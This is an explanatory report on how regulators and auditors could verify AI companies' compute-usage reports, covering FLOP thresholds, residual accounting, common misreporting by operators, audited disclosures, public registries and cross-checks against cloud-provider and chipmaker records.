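# Verifying compute-usage reports without trusting the reporting party

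## What a compute-usage report claims and how it can be false

In a compute-usage report, a company that runs large numbers of AI chips states how much computing those chips did over some period and what the computing was for. The United States began to demand such figures from AI developers in 2023, and by 2026 several proposals to slow AI research depended on them. The company keeps the records and may have a reason to distort them, so anyone who relies on the figures needs a way to check them without trusting the company.

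"Compute" means the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it with data and algorithms as one of the three technical inputs to AI. Governments took an interest in counting chips because, unlike data and code, which can be copied freely, chips are physical objects that sit in buildings and draw power.

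The usual unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second; a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Chips never sustain their top speed in real work, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A job's utilisation is the share of the top speed that it achieves. Operators also count chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, whatever it computes, so this measure is cruder but requires no knowledge of the job.

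Most AI work is either training or inference. Training makes or changes a model by using a large body of data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. The operator is the party that runs the chips, the declaration is the operator's statement of what the chips did, and the verifier is the party that checks the declaration without trusting the operator.

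Take an operator with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (a round figure, close to that of Nvidia's H100). Thirty days hold about 2.6 million seconds, so the most these chips could do in a month is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At 40% utilisation they do about 1.0 × 10²⁶. In chip-hours the month comes to 72 million, however hard the chips work.

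### Who wants the reports

The early rules concerned single models. US Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model and what their adversarial tests of it had found. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The operator in the example would cross the European threshold in under three days and the American one in twenty-nine. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds only as a first filter. They consider training compute a crude proxy for danger, but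 one that a company can calculate before it releases a model, or even before it trains one.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal duty to report, but the European presumption remained in force. Three months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. The US government has since turned to company pledges. Russian state media reported on a December 2026 White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). In the statement, six companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pledge to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. The commitments that Sputnik lists do not include reporting compute.

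The 2026 proposals go beyond single models to how a company divides all its compute. Their proponents want to slow, or "pace", AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its August proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that companies spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) mentions the possibility of a flat 10% cap on compute for AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would act only once automated research passed a set risk threshold, and would then use incentives to move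 compute and talent towards other work.

Employees of frontier developers have their own reason to want checked figures. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing. According to Fortune (2026), their motive was that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so each company wants proof that the others have slowed too.

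Under a FLOP threshold, an operator gains by understating its compute usage. If the rule instead caps research as a percentage of total compute, the operator can also gain by overstating the hours it spent serving customers, because those hours increase the total against which the regulator measures research.

### Accuracy, completeness and the residual

Sastry and colleagues write that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is more true of measuring and reporting than of verifying. Anyone who controls the machines can get a fair estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. An outsider has to rely on someone else for the chip count, the running time and the description of the job. A UN brief (2025) is worded slightly more cautiously, and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify today or in the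 near future.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses are in order and checking that no large use has gone undeclared. Because the paper is about treaties, the first task includes checking both that the operator did the work it declared and that the work obeyed the agreed rules. For a usage report, the accuracy of the declaration comes first. To check for undeclared uses, the verifier must account for all the work in the data centres it knows about and rule out the existence of others. A large use means thousands of high-end chips running for several months; much smaller violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise. Lifland makes the same division for company audits.

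An operator needs only one gap to hide a violation, so Baker and colleagues put a scheme's chance of detecting a violation at roughly that of its weakest part. If the checks on declared work caught 95% of false entries and the search for undeclared work caught 20% of it, the scheme would have about a 20% chance of catching a violation. Baker and colleagues caution that this rule ignores small violations in several places, which can add up to a large one.

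Compute accounting ties accuracy and completeness together with a subtraction:

total compute − checked declared uses = residual.

The residual is the work that no checked declaration explains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator would use the residual to argue that it committed no violation. The operator adds up its declared and verified uses, subtracts the total from the most its chips could have done, and shows that too little remains for a violation.

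In the running example, the month's total is 72 million chip-hours. If the verifier has confirmed 45 million chip-hours of inference, 20 million of training and 4 million of idle time, the residual is 3 million, about 4% of the total. At 40% utilisation, the residual could supply 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold. At the chips' theoretical peak, it could supply 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. No real job reaches the peak, but whether the residual could exceed the threshold depends on how efficient the verifier thinks a determined operator could be. How small the residual must be also depends on the rule being verified.

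The subtraction also has a blind side: chips that never enter the total never appear in the residual.

### How the figures go wrong

A report can omit chips and still be internally consistent. If the operator leaves out 20,000 of its 100,000 chips, the accounts for the other 80,000 still balance, but the omitted chips can do about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the month at 40% utilisation, twice the European threshold. Some omissions arise from real ambiguity about whose chips they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers work mainly on rented capacity. For such a developer, a report covering only owned chips could be accurate on every line and still omit most of the compute used.

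A report can also understate hours. Dropping six of the thirty days for every chip removes the same 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips are still in the total, so a verifier with independent evidence that they were running will find the missing days in the residual. A report that counts FLOP can also understate utilisation. Declaring 30% utilisation for chips that ran at 40% omits 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if the report states every chip and every hour correctly.

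A report can mislabel what chips were used for and still have correct totals. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketch a report in which the company logs the chip-hours, chip type, time window and user of every job, then sorts the jobs into categories. Their sample disclosure for a company under no restriction gives 64% to research on capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% to idle chips, with the rest in smaller items. In the running example, relabelling a tenth of the month's chip-hours from research to serving customers would shift 7.2 million chip-hours without changing any physical count. It is hard to tell a job's purpose from the chips themselves because, as Scher and Thiergart explain, training and other AI jobs consist of the same basic arithmetic. Dean and Larsen also admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, and they warn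 that jobs can be misclassified without any intent to deceive.

Splitting one run among several entities is harder to deal with, because every declaration can be accurate and complete. If four companies with 25,000 chips each trained one model together for a month, each would truthfully report about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would have taken 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but no single report would show a run above a 10²⁶ threshold. Scher and Thiergart take the problem seriously because better methods of distributed training may let sites of around 5,000 chips combine for one large run. To detect such a split, someone has to compare several operators' declarations and check which model each job served.

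### Honest differences of counting

Two engineers can honestly report different totals for the same training run because they can measure compute in different ways. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that no standard method existed. One approach estimates compute from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. As a rule of thumb, training a language model of the usual design takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens needs roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. The other approach counts the operations the hardware executed, which often gives a higher figure.

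Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that an operator reports at 10²⁵ FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. This difference can arise without the operator lying. Training passes data forward through the network's layers, then works backward through them to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recompute them when needed. The chips perform those operations twice, but a count based on the model includes them only once.

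There are therefore two measures of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation divides the operations the model requires by the number the chips could have done at peak in the same time. Hardware FLOP utilisation divides the operations the chips executed by that same number. If hardware utilisation in Scher and Thiergart's case were 60%, model utilisation would be 40%, and the 100,000 chips would finish the run in a little under three days by either measure.

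If a verifier measures the operations the hardware performed and subtracts a declaration based on the model, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP will be left over even when the run is honest. The totals alone don't show whether those extra operations were recomputation or undeclared work, and Scher and Thiergart identify this as a gap that a violator might exploit. Counting in chip-hours doesn't solve the problem, because the verifier must still determine whether the declared job needed that many hours.

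Engineers can also disagree about which work counts toward a model's compute. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of material). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Adding 14% to a run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP brings it to 1.08 × 10²⁶, which would put it over a threshold of 10²⁶. Those percentages are from 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the choice probably matters more now than those figures suggest. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a project uses upstream of its final system.

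Categories of use raise the same difficulty. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's filing for its stock-market listing puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion, or 27%, went on serving paying customers. The outlet separately estimates the cost of free access to Claude at no more than $640 million. Counting free users as customers would raise the share to as much as 34%. These figures are in dollars rather than chip-hours, and part of the split is the outlet's own estimate, but a rule that set a minimum share for outside customers would have to specify whether free users count before anyone could call a company's report false.

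### What could replace the operator's word

Lifland, like Dean and Larsen, would rely on outside auditors with access to the company's internal records. Such audits could feed a public registry, a shared database where reports are published and can be compared. Others would use records held by other firms, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips and the chipmakers that sell them. Heim and Koessler name compute providers as one possible outside check. A more technical approach is attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a statement about its own activity. Baker and colleagues consider both attestation and sensors separate from the chips, such as power meters, but expect determined operators to get around both until much more research is done. The last approach is to check the computation itself. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*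 (Cankaya, 2026) proposes rerunning declared jobs on trusted machines and comparing the results. Cryptographers hope to provide the same assurance with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation took place as stated without revealing its secret inputs.

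## The case for audited disclosures and a public registry

Auditors could start on compute reports now, because most of the records they need already exist. Large clusters run scheduling software that assigns each job to particular chips and logs who submitted it and how long it ran. Companies also split their compute costs between research and customers for their own accounts, as Anthropic did in its stock-market filing. Signed measurements and sensors need much more research before they could stop a determined operator. The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could order AI companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, but that preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

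Much of the enforcement would come from people, since a company that passed off a large research programme as customer service would need many engineers to keep quiet. The AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties were harsh, interviews with staff and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divided its compute. It would still prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. They could work for a government agency, though creating one with the power to compel audits might take an act of Congress, or for private bodies that the government certifies, on the model of college accreditors or the societies that inspect ships. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already had employee-level access to Anthropic's systems.

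### What the auditors would check

Lifland calls his version of the idea verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD. A company would regularly report how much of its compute went to AI research and development, safety research, and external inference (running models for outside customers). He offers these categories as examples, so a regulator could choose different ones. Outside auditors would verify the report, ideally with government support.

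Auditors must establish that the compute they can see was used as the company claims, and that the company is using no compute they can't see. To check the compute they can see, they could take a job logged as external inference and look for the corresponding customer requests and bills. The AI Futures Project would also have auditors check that the company does not train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise, a friendly customer could pay for inference, use it to produce training data and give the data back to the company, and compute used for research would be recorded as customer inference. Looking for compute outside the auditors' view is harder because it requires an independent count of the company's chips.

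The smallest category determines how accurate the auditors have to be. If the operator with 100,000 chips had to follow the AI Futures Project's example shares, at least 50.4 million of its 72 million monthly chip-hours would go to outside customers and 18 million to published safety research, leaving 3.6 million for making models more capable. If an auditor mistook another 3.6 million chip-hours of this restricted research for customer service, the error would be only 5% of the total, but the company would have doubled its restricted research. Even with honest reports, safety research could also advance capabilities. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that it would do so about as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities directly.

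Auditors would also struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since most projects contain some of both. The AI Futures Project proposes that they instead check whether the company published the code and results, which is easier. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would then pay for all of the compute and share the benefit with its competitors. But safety researchers might avoid the company's best methods, because publication would reveal them, and their work would then be less relevant to the models that matter. The group would therefore start with a minimum of around 5%, allow some redactions and raise the minimum if the arrangement worked.

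### Why plans to slow research need the figures

Lifland claims that nearly every proposal to slow AI research, short of switching off the chips, depends on disclosures of this kind. A company can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. This applies even to rules that never mention compute, such as a rule that a company must wait some months before using a new model in its own research. To enforce that rule, someone has to tell internal jobs from external ones, confirm that no internal job runs the new model, rule out an outside customer doing the research on the company's behalf, and account for all the remaining chips. Rules that demand safeguards also depend on disclosures, because a company could disable the safeguards on hidden chips, and because the regulator needs some restriction to impose if the company fails to meet the requirements,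 such as a halt to large training runs.

Lifland argues that if only the large training runs were policed, which are the hardest to hide, researchers would go on improving their algorithms through smaller experiments while the large runs waited for approval. The unused improvements would create what he calls a "software overhang", and capabilities could jump when a large run went ahead. In the meantime, China or others might steal the improvements. A rule that also slows the experiments has to govern how a company divides its compute from month to month.

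The argument gets some support from people who are less sure that AI research should slow down. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want companies to share more about how far they have automated their research, but would limit legal mandates for public disclosure to risk management. Yet the IFP plan they work from relies on incentives to move compute out of dangerous research, and it is hard to see how a government could reward that move without verified figures for how the compute was used before and after.

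None of this makes the audits reliable, and Lifland rates his confidence in the overall argument as medium. Cankaya, writing about agreements between states, expects that checking only aggregates, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would not be enough. The AI Futures Project largely accepts this for international deals. A government can tamper with equipment and supply chains in ways a company probably can't, so the group wants hardware checks, such as network taps, before the US and China rely on each other's figures. Audits look most promising within one country, where auditors have legal backing.

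### From private reports to a public registry

Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than verification. The case for publication is stronger when several operators split one training run, because only someone with all their reports can add up the compute used. A registry would also let a verifier match a cloud company's entries against those of its tenants, so that rented chips are counted only once. If the registry keeps old entries, a company can't quietly revise last year's figures.

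Proposals for international control build on the same records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists data-centre usage reports among the next steps for national regulators. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would monitor the national systems. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips, which would give their governments a strong reason to set one up.

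The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes furthest. Its Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, has the US and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the deal has to hold even if both governments are trying to cheat, because neither trusts the other. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. Every chip would go to a secure data centre that both sides can audit.

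Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a public database in which any data centre that trains AI would have to enter basic facts about its operations, such as the size of its training runs. The data centre would also have to be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed to be running. Plan A favours a version in which outsiders could study much more, including most research code and logs. It argues that a cheat might outwit a small, overworked team of inspectors but could not predict every analysis that the public might run.

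Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The comparison makes registration look ordinary, and there are far fewer AI chip factories than pharmacies. It helps less with the contents of the database, because a pharmacist can count pills, but a compute registry has to record what a job was for, and honest people may disagree about that.

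### The life of a usage certificate

A registry can store whole reports or divide them into certificates, each serving as proof of a fixed amount of one kind of use. In electricity markets, for example, a renewable-energy certificate represents one megawatt-hour from a particular plant. A compute certificate might represent 1,000 chip-hours of external inference.

An operator's scheduler would log the compute used, such as 1,000 chip-hours of inference at one site on one day, and an auditor would compare the log with customers' requests. Once the auditor approved the figure, the registry's administrator would issue a certificate to the operator's account. The certificate would carry a unique serial number tied to those chips and hours, so the administrator could reject a second claim to the same work.

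Transferring certificates matters mostly for rented chips. When an AI developer uses chips owned by a cloud company, the cloud company passes the certificate to the developer, and the use then counts only in the developer's report. At the end of the month, the developer submits its certificates to show that it devoted the required share of its compute to customers. The registry then cancels them so that nobody can submit or sell them again.

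The serial number prevents double counting, but it can't correct a false measurement that an auditor approved at the start. Registries of fuel and carbon credits have had problems with this kind of fraud.

Operators would also apply for certificates only when they wanted credit for the use, so a company close to a cap on research would not request one for more research. A regulator could shift the burden of proof to the operator by treating every chip-hour without a certificate as restricted research. If the operator in the example held certificates for 68 million of its 72 million chip-hours, the other 4 million would count against its allowance of 3.6 million, and it would have to explain the excess. This rule works only if the regulator has the operator's correct total chip-hours.

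The job log that Lifland's colleagues Dean and Larsen sketched covers part of what a record must contain. The ways a report can be false determine the rest.

| Entry in the record | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Site, owner of the chips and user of the compute | Rented chips that appear twice or not at all |
| Type and number of chips | Claims of more work than the chips could do |
| Start and end times | Missing days and overlapping claims |
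| Chip-hours, plus FLOP and the method of counting it | Confusion between the operations a model needs and those the chips executed |
| Category of use, with the definition in force | Relabelled jobs and disputes over cases such as free users |
| Model or project that the job served | Runs split among several companies |
| Evidence examined and name of the auditor | Approvals for which nobody is answerable |
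| Serial number and status | Second use of a cancelled certificate |

The entry for the model or project would also help the registry count compute used before the main training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting this upstream compute, which requires records that link, for example, a job that generated training data in March to the model that used the data in June.

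### Allowances that companies can trade

Certificates with serial numbers and owners can also be traded in a market. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose such a market for the computing that companies do when they deploy AI, which is mostly inference. They propose it to improve efficiency, cut emissions, and let universities and small companies earn money by using less compute, rather than to slow research.

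They estimate that a typical query and answer of 750 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, their figure for OpenAI, that comes to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and 7.3 × 10²⁶ a year, which they round up to 10²⁷.

In a cap-and-trade system, an authority sets a limit on the total and issues allowances that add up to it. A company that needs less than it holds can sell the rest, and a company that exceeds its holdings pays a heavy penalty. Most of the large carbon markets give allowances away free, and Bornstein and Bedi describe two formulas for doing so. Under grandfathering, a company's allowance depends on its own past:

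allowance = γ × historical use,

where γ is a factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a company that used 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the baseline year would receive allowances for 6.6 × 10²⁶.

Benchmarking instead bases a company's allowances on what it produces. The authority multiplies the company's output, say tonnes of steel, by a standard amount of pollution per tonne, and may adjust the result with an "assistance factor" for particular companies. For AI, the output could be tokens served and the benchmark could be FLOP per token. An efficient company would receive more allowances than it needed.

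Each formula gives a company a different reason to lie. Under grandfathering, a company gains by exaggerating its use in the baseline year. An exaggeration of 11% would cancel the whole cut in the example. Once trading starts, it gains by understating its use. Benchmarking rewards a company for overstating the number of tokens it served. An auditor could check that number against bills for paying customers, but it would be harder to check for free users.

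Bornstein and Bedi write that "one cannot incentivize what one cannot measure". They are discussing AI's environmental impact, and they cite papers in which Google and Mistral quantified their own emissions and water consumption. Self-published figures can show that measurement is possible, but a market would need more than that because participants could profit from reporting false FLOP counts.

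Using the same registry to enforce a cap on inference and a cap on research could deter false labels. The AI Futures Project's minimum of 70% for customers gives a company a reason to label research as inference, while a cap on inference gives it a reason to label inference as something else. If both rules used the same records, a false label that helped the company under one rule would hurt it under the other.

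### Why a unit for pricing does not measure use

Markets have begun to settle on units for compute that a registry could adopt. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most relevant. In May 2026, the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced futures contracts on compute, subject to regulatory approval. Their unit is one Nvidia H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for one hour, and preset coefficients convert other chips into it. A contract covers 730 chip-hours, about one chip for a month, and settles in cash against an index of rental prices. In China, the company DataCanvas bills customers in a unit called the DCU, which is 312 trillion FLOP per second for one hour.

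That rate is the top speed of Nvidia's older A100, so one DCU is 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An H100-hour, at the round figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a little over three DCU. Both totals assume that the chip runs at its rated speed for the full hour. At 40% utilisation, the H100 would do only 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If a tenant rented it and left it idle, it would do none, but the tenant would owe the same rent, since the price is for access to the chip. An hour of research and an hour of customer service also count the same, because the unit doesn't depend on what the chip is used for.

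Even the rated speed depends on which line of the data sheet one reads. Bornstein and Bedi put the H100 at 133.8 trillion FLOP per second, less than a seventh of the round figure above. Nvidia's lower rating leaves out the specialised matrix units that do most of the arithmetic in AI. A registry that recorded FLOP without naming the convention could be wrong by a factor of more than seven even if everyone reported honestly.

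Li and colleagues argue that rated capacity differs from usable compute for reasons data sheets can't capture. Chips wait for each other over the network, slow down when they overheat, break, or share their time with other jobs. The gap varies from hour to hour, so only measurement during operation can reveal it. They also found that conversion factors calibrated in practice differed from those projected from data sheets by 10.5% for Nvidia's H200 and 74.2% for AMD's MI300X. Some caution is warranted because Li and colleagues are promoting their own unit and tested it on ten servers at one site in Shanghai.

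Their test includes a check that would suit a registry. The site's servers were equivalent to 59.5 of the new units, so they could deliver at most about 42,800 unit-hours in a 720-hour month. At 78% use, they would deliver roughly 33,400, and the site billed for 33,000. An auditor could reject any bill above the ceiling without knowing anything about the jobs. A bill below it shows only that the site's figures are consistent with each other, since the 78% came from the site's own records.

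Sellers of compute also tend to lie by overstating their capacity, whereas companies subject to a FLOP threshold tend to understate their usage. Li and colleagues propose spot-checking sites often enough that overclaiming loses money on average. Customers have an interest in catching overclaims, but they lose nothing when a company underreports its compute use to a regulator.

### Audits already agreed or proposed

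The audits US companies have accepted so far, and those Congress is considering, deal mainly with risk. The White House pledge to hire outside auditors does not cover compute reports, according to Sputnik's list of its terms. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would extend incident reporting to internal models with a demonstrated ability to speed up AI research. As Fist and colleagues describe these provisions, a company could comply with them without disclosing how many chip-hours it used for research.

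Voluntary sharing has come closer. The AI Futures Project lists compute allocation among the facts companies could share with outsiders, and says that many companies have begun to share risk-relevant information with METR for its Frontier Risk Report. It also suggests that governments practise verifying external inference before they enforce any minimum. This would test whether there are enough auditors. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an emerging group of outside evaluators that includes METR, Apollo and SecureBio, but says that they often have few resources and see little of how companies develop their models. The institutions needed for an early start exist, but they would have to be much larger to examine 72 million chip-hours a month at each of several companies.

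The US government already collects some information about chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to identify their customers and to have an outside laboratory confirm their chips' performance. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a further rule, in force since 19 November, that requires suppliers to have a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips shipped to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts US-headquartered buyers if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. These records can help establish who has chips and who rents them, but they don't cover how the chips were used.

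## The case for checking reports against cloud and chipmaker records

A company that rents chips to a developer keeps its own record of the hours used, because it has to send a bill. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators should use this record. They compare these "compute providers", which include cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, to banks, which already have to keep records, confirm who their customers are and act against illicit payments.

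A developer near a FLOP threshold has an incentive to underreport its compute hours, but its cloud provider loses money on every hour it fails to bill. The provider can't overbill for long either, because the customer would refuse to pay. Heim and colleagues consider billing records difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. In their scheme, the provider would compare the developer's declaration with its own records, and could tell the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

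### What each record shows about a training run

Providers can measure a customer's compute at several levels, from the hardware the customer can use down to the operations inside each chip. The crudest measure is the number and type of chips reserved for the customer. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the time available gives an upper limit on the customer's compute. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilisation, a customer would need about 38,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 H100s, which would be enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the same assumptions. Few customers rent on either scale, so providers can use this measure to decide which customers to examine. It can't show that a training run took place, because the same chips could have run a chatbot or sat idle.

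Billed hours narrow this down only if the customer pays by use. Providers bill some servers by the second or the hour, but customers reserve others for days or months and pay for them regardless of what they run.

Network records reveal more about the kind of job. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results, so heavy traffic among thousands of servers suggests a single large job. A training run also exchanges little data with the outside world, whereas a chatbot receives questions and returns answers all day. Providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can help show whether chips elsewhere took part in the run. These records don't reveal which model the chips were training or how many FLOP they performed.

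Power readings distinguish idle hours from working ones, since a busy chip draws far more electricity. They are a poor guide to FLOP because moving data also takes energy and power does not rise in proportion to the arithmetic. Estimating FLOP from power therefore requires calibration for each type of chip.

Performance counters, which are circuits on the chip that count events such as instructions executed, give the most detailed measure. A provider can use them to estimate the operations performed without assuming how heavily the chip was used. The count is still only an upper limit for a particular training run, because some of the operations may have belonged to other work. Reading the counters can also require privileged access to the server. A provider may lack that access if the customer has rented a bare machine and installed all the software itself, though the provider still controls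 the network.

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already collect server and network data to improve their services. Providers do not normally inspect a customer's code or data.

### A worked reconciliation

The figures in this example are invented. A developer rents 20,000 chips from one provider for a 30-day month, and the provider bills it for 14.4 million chip-hours. The developer reports only 11 million, of which 7 million went to serving customers and 4 million to small experiments. The provider's other records help explain the missing 3.4 million.

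| Part of the gap | Chip-hours | What the provider's records show | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time on reserved chips | 1.2 million | Servers drew only idle power | Innocent |
| A job that ran past the end of the month | 0.5 million | 5,000 chips worked through the last 100 hours and into the next month | Innocent if the job appears in the next report |
| No explanation | 1.7 million | 8,500 chips drew full power for 200 hours and exchanged heavy traffic | Inquiry |

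At 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours amount to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the European threshold. That is too little for a very large training run, but it could be part of a run split across several providers, or research that the developer left out to stay under a cap. It could also be a failed run that the engineers restarted and forgot to report. The developer could resolve this by showing an auditor the job's logs.

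The provider needs power readings for each server to find those 8,500 chips. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server, draws 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.2 when idle. If the developer had left out only the job that ran past the end of the month, the 20,000 chips would have used about 12.1 million kilowatt-hours. The site's meter shows 13.4 million. The unexplained work accounts for the excess, but so would busy chips that drew 12% more power than expected, and the provider can't tell which from the site's total.

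The records can also disagree with the report when the totals match. Suppose the developer reports that it used 7 million chip-hours to serve customers, but the chips sent almost no data out of the cluster for 2 million of those hours. A customer might have stored a large archive in the same cluster and paid the developer to process it there, in which case the developer should have a contract and a bill. If it has neither, the chips may have been generating training data or training a model. Reclassifying those hours would cut the share of reported compute used to serve customers from 64% to 45%.

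Had the developer reported more hours than the provider billed, the verifier would first check whether it had also rented chips elsewhere.

### The chipmaker as a third record-holder

A chipmaker knows how many chips it sold and to whom, so its sales records can be used to check the chip counts that both cloud providers and developers report. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, also collects live data through software called Fleet Intelligence. As Nvidia describes it, a small program on each server reads the chips' power, temperature and utilisation and sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays them by site. The chips can also sign a statement of their own configuration, which Nvidia compares with the expected values to confirm that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. The signed statement does not cover the utilisation readings, and only Nvidia's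 two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support this check.

The customer installs Nvidia's monitoring software. Nvidia first presented the service as optional, with customer-managed data, and said that its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the service unlikely to prevent smuggling because an operator could decline to take part.

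That has changed for some customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that Nvidia would require the software at "neoclouds" based outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will also inspect sites in person after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the one operator in this report's running example has. The requirement is meant to establish where chips are, and it does not apply to American clouds and developers, even though most of the pacing proposals depend on their reports.

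A chipmaker's records also cover only its own chips. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia now accounts for 39% of the leading developers' agreements for future computing, down from over 80% in 2023–2025, as those developers turn to their own chips and to rival suppliers. A verifier would therefore need records from several chipmakers, some of which are also AI developers.

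A chipmaker is not a neutral witness against its own customers either. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a major Nvidia customer when it came under suspicion of diverting restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then passed to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November.

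### When the provider is not independent

The argument from billing is weakest for the largest developers. Google runs its own data centres, so no outside provider keeps a second record. In other cases the provider has a stake in the customer's success. Heim and colleagues pointed in 2024 to the close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They think such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both companies profit if the developer's models improve quickly.

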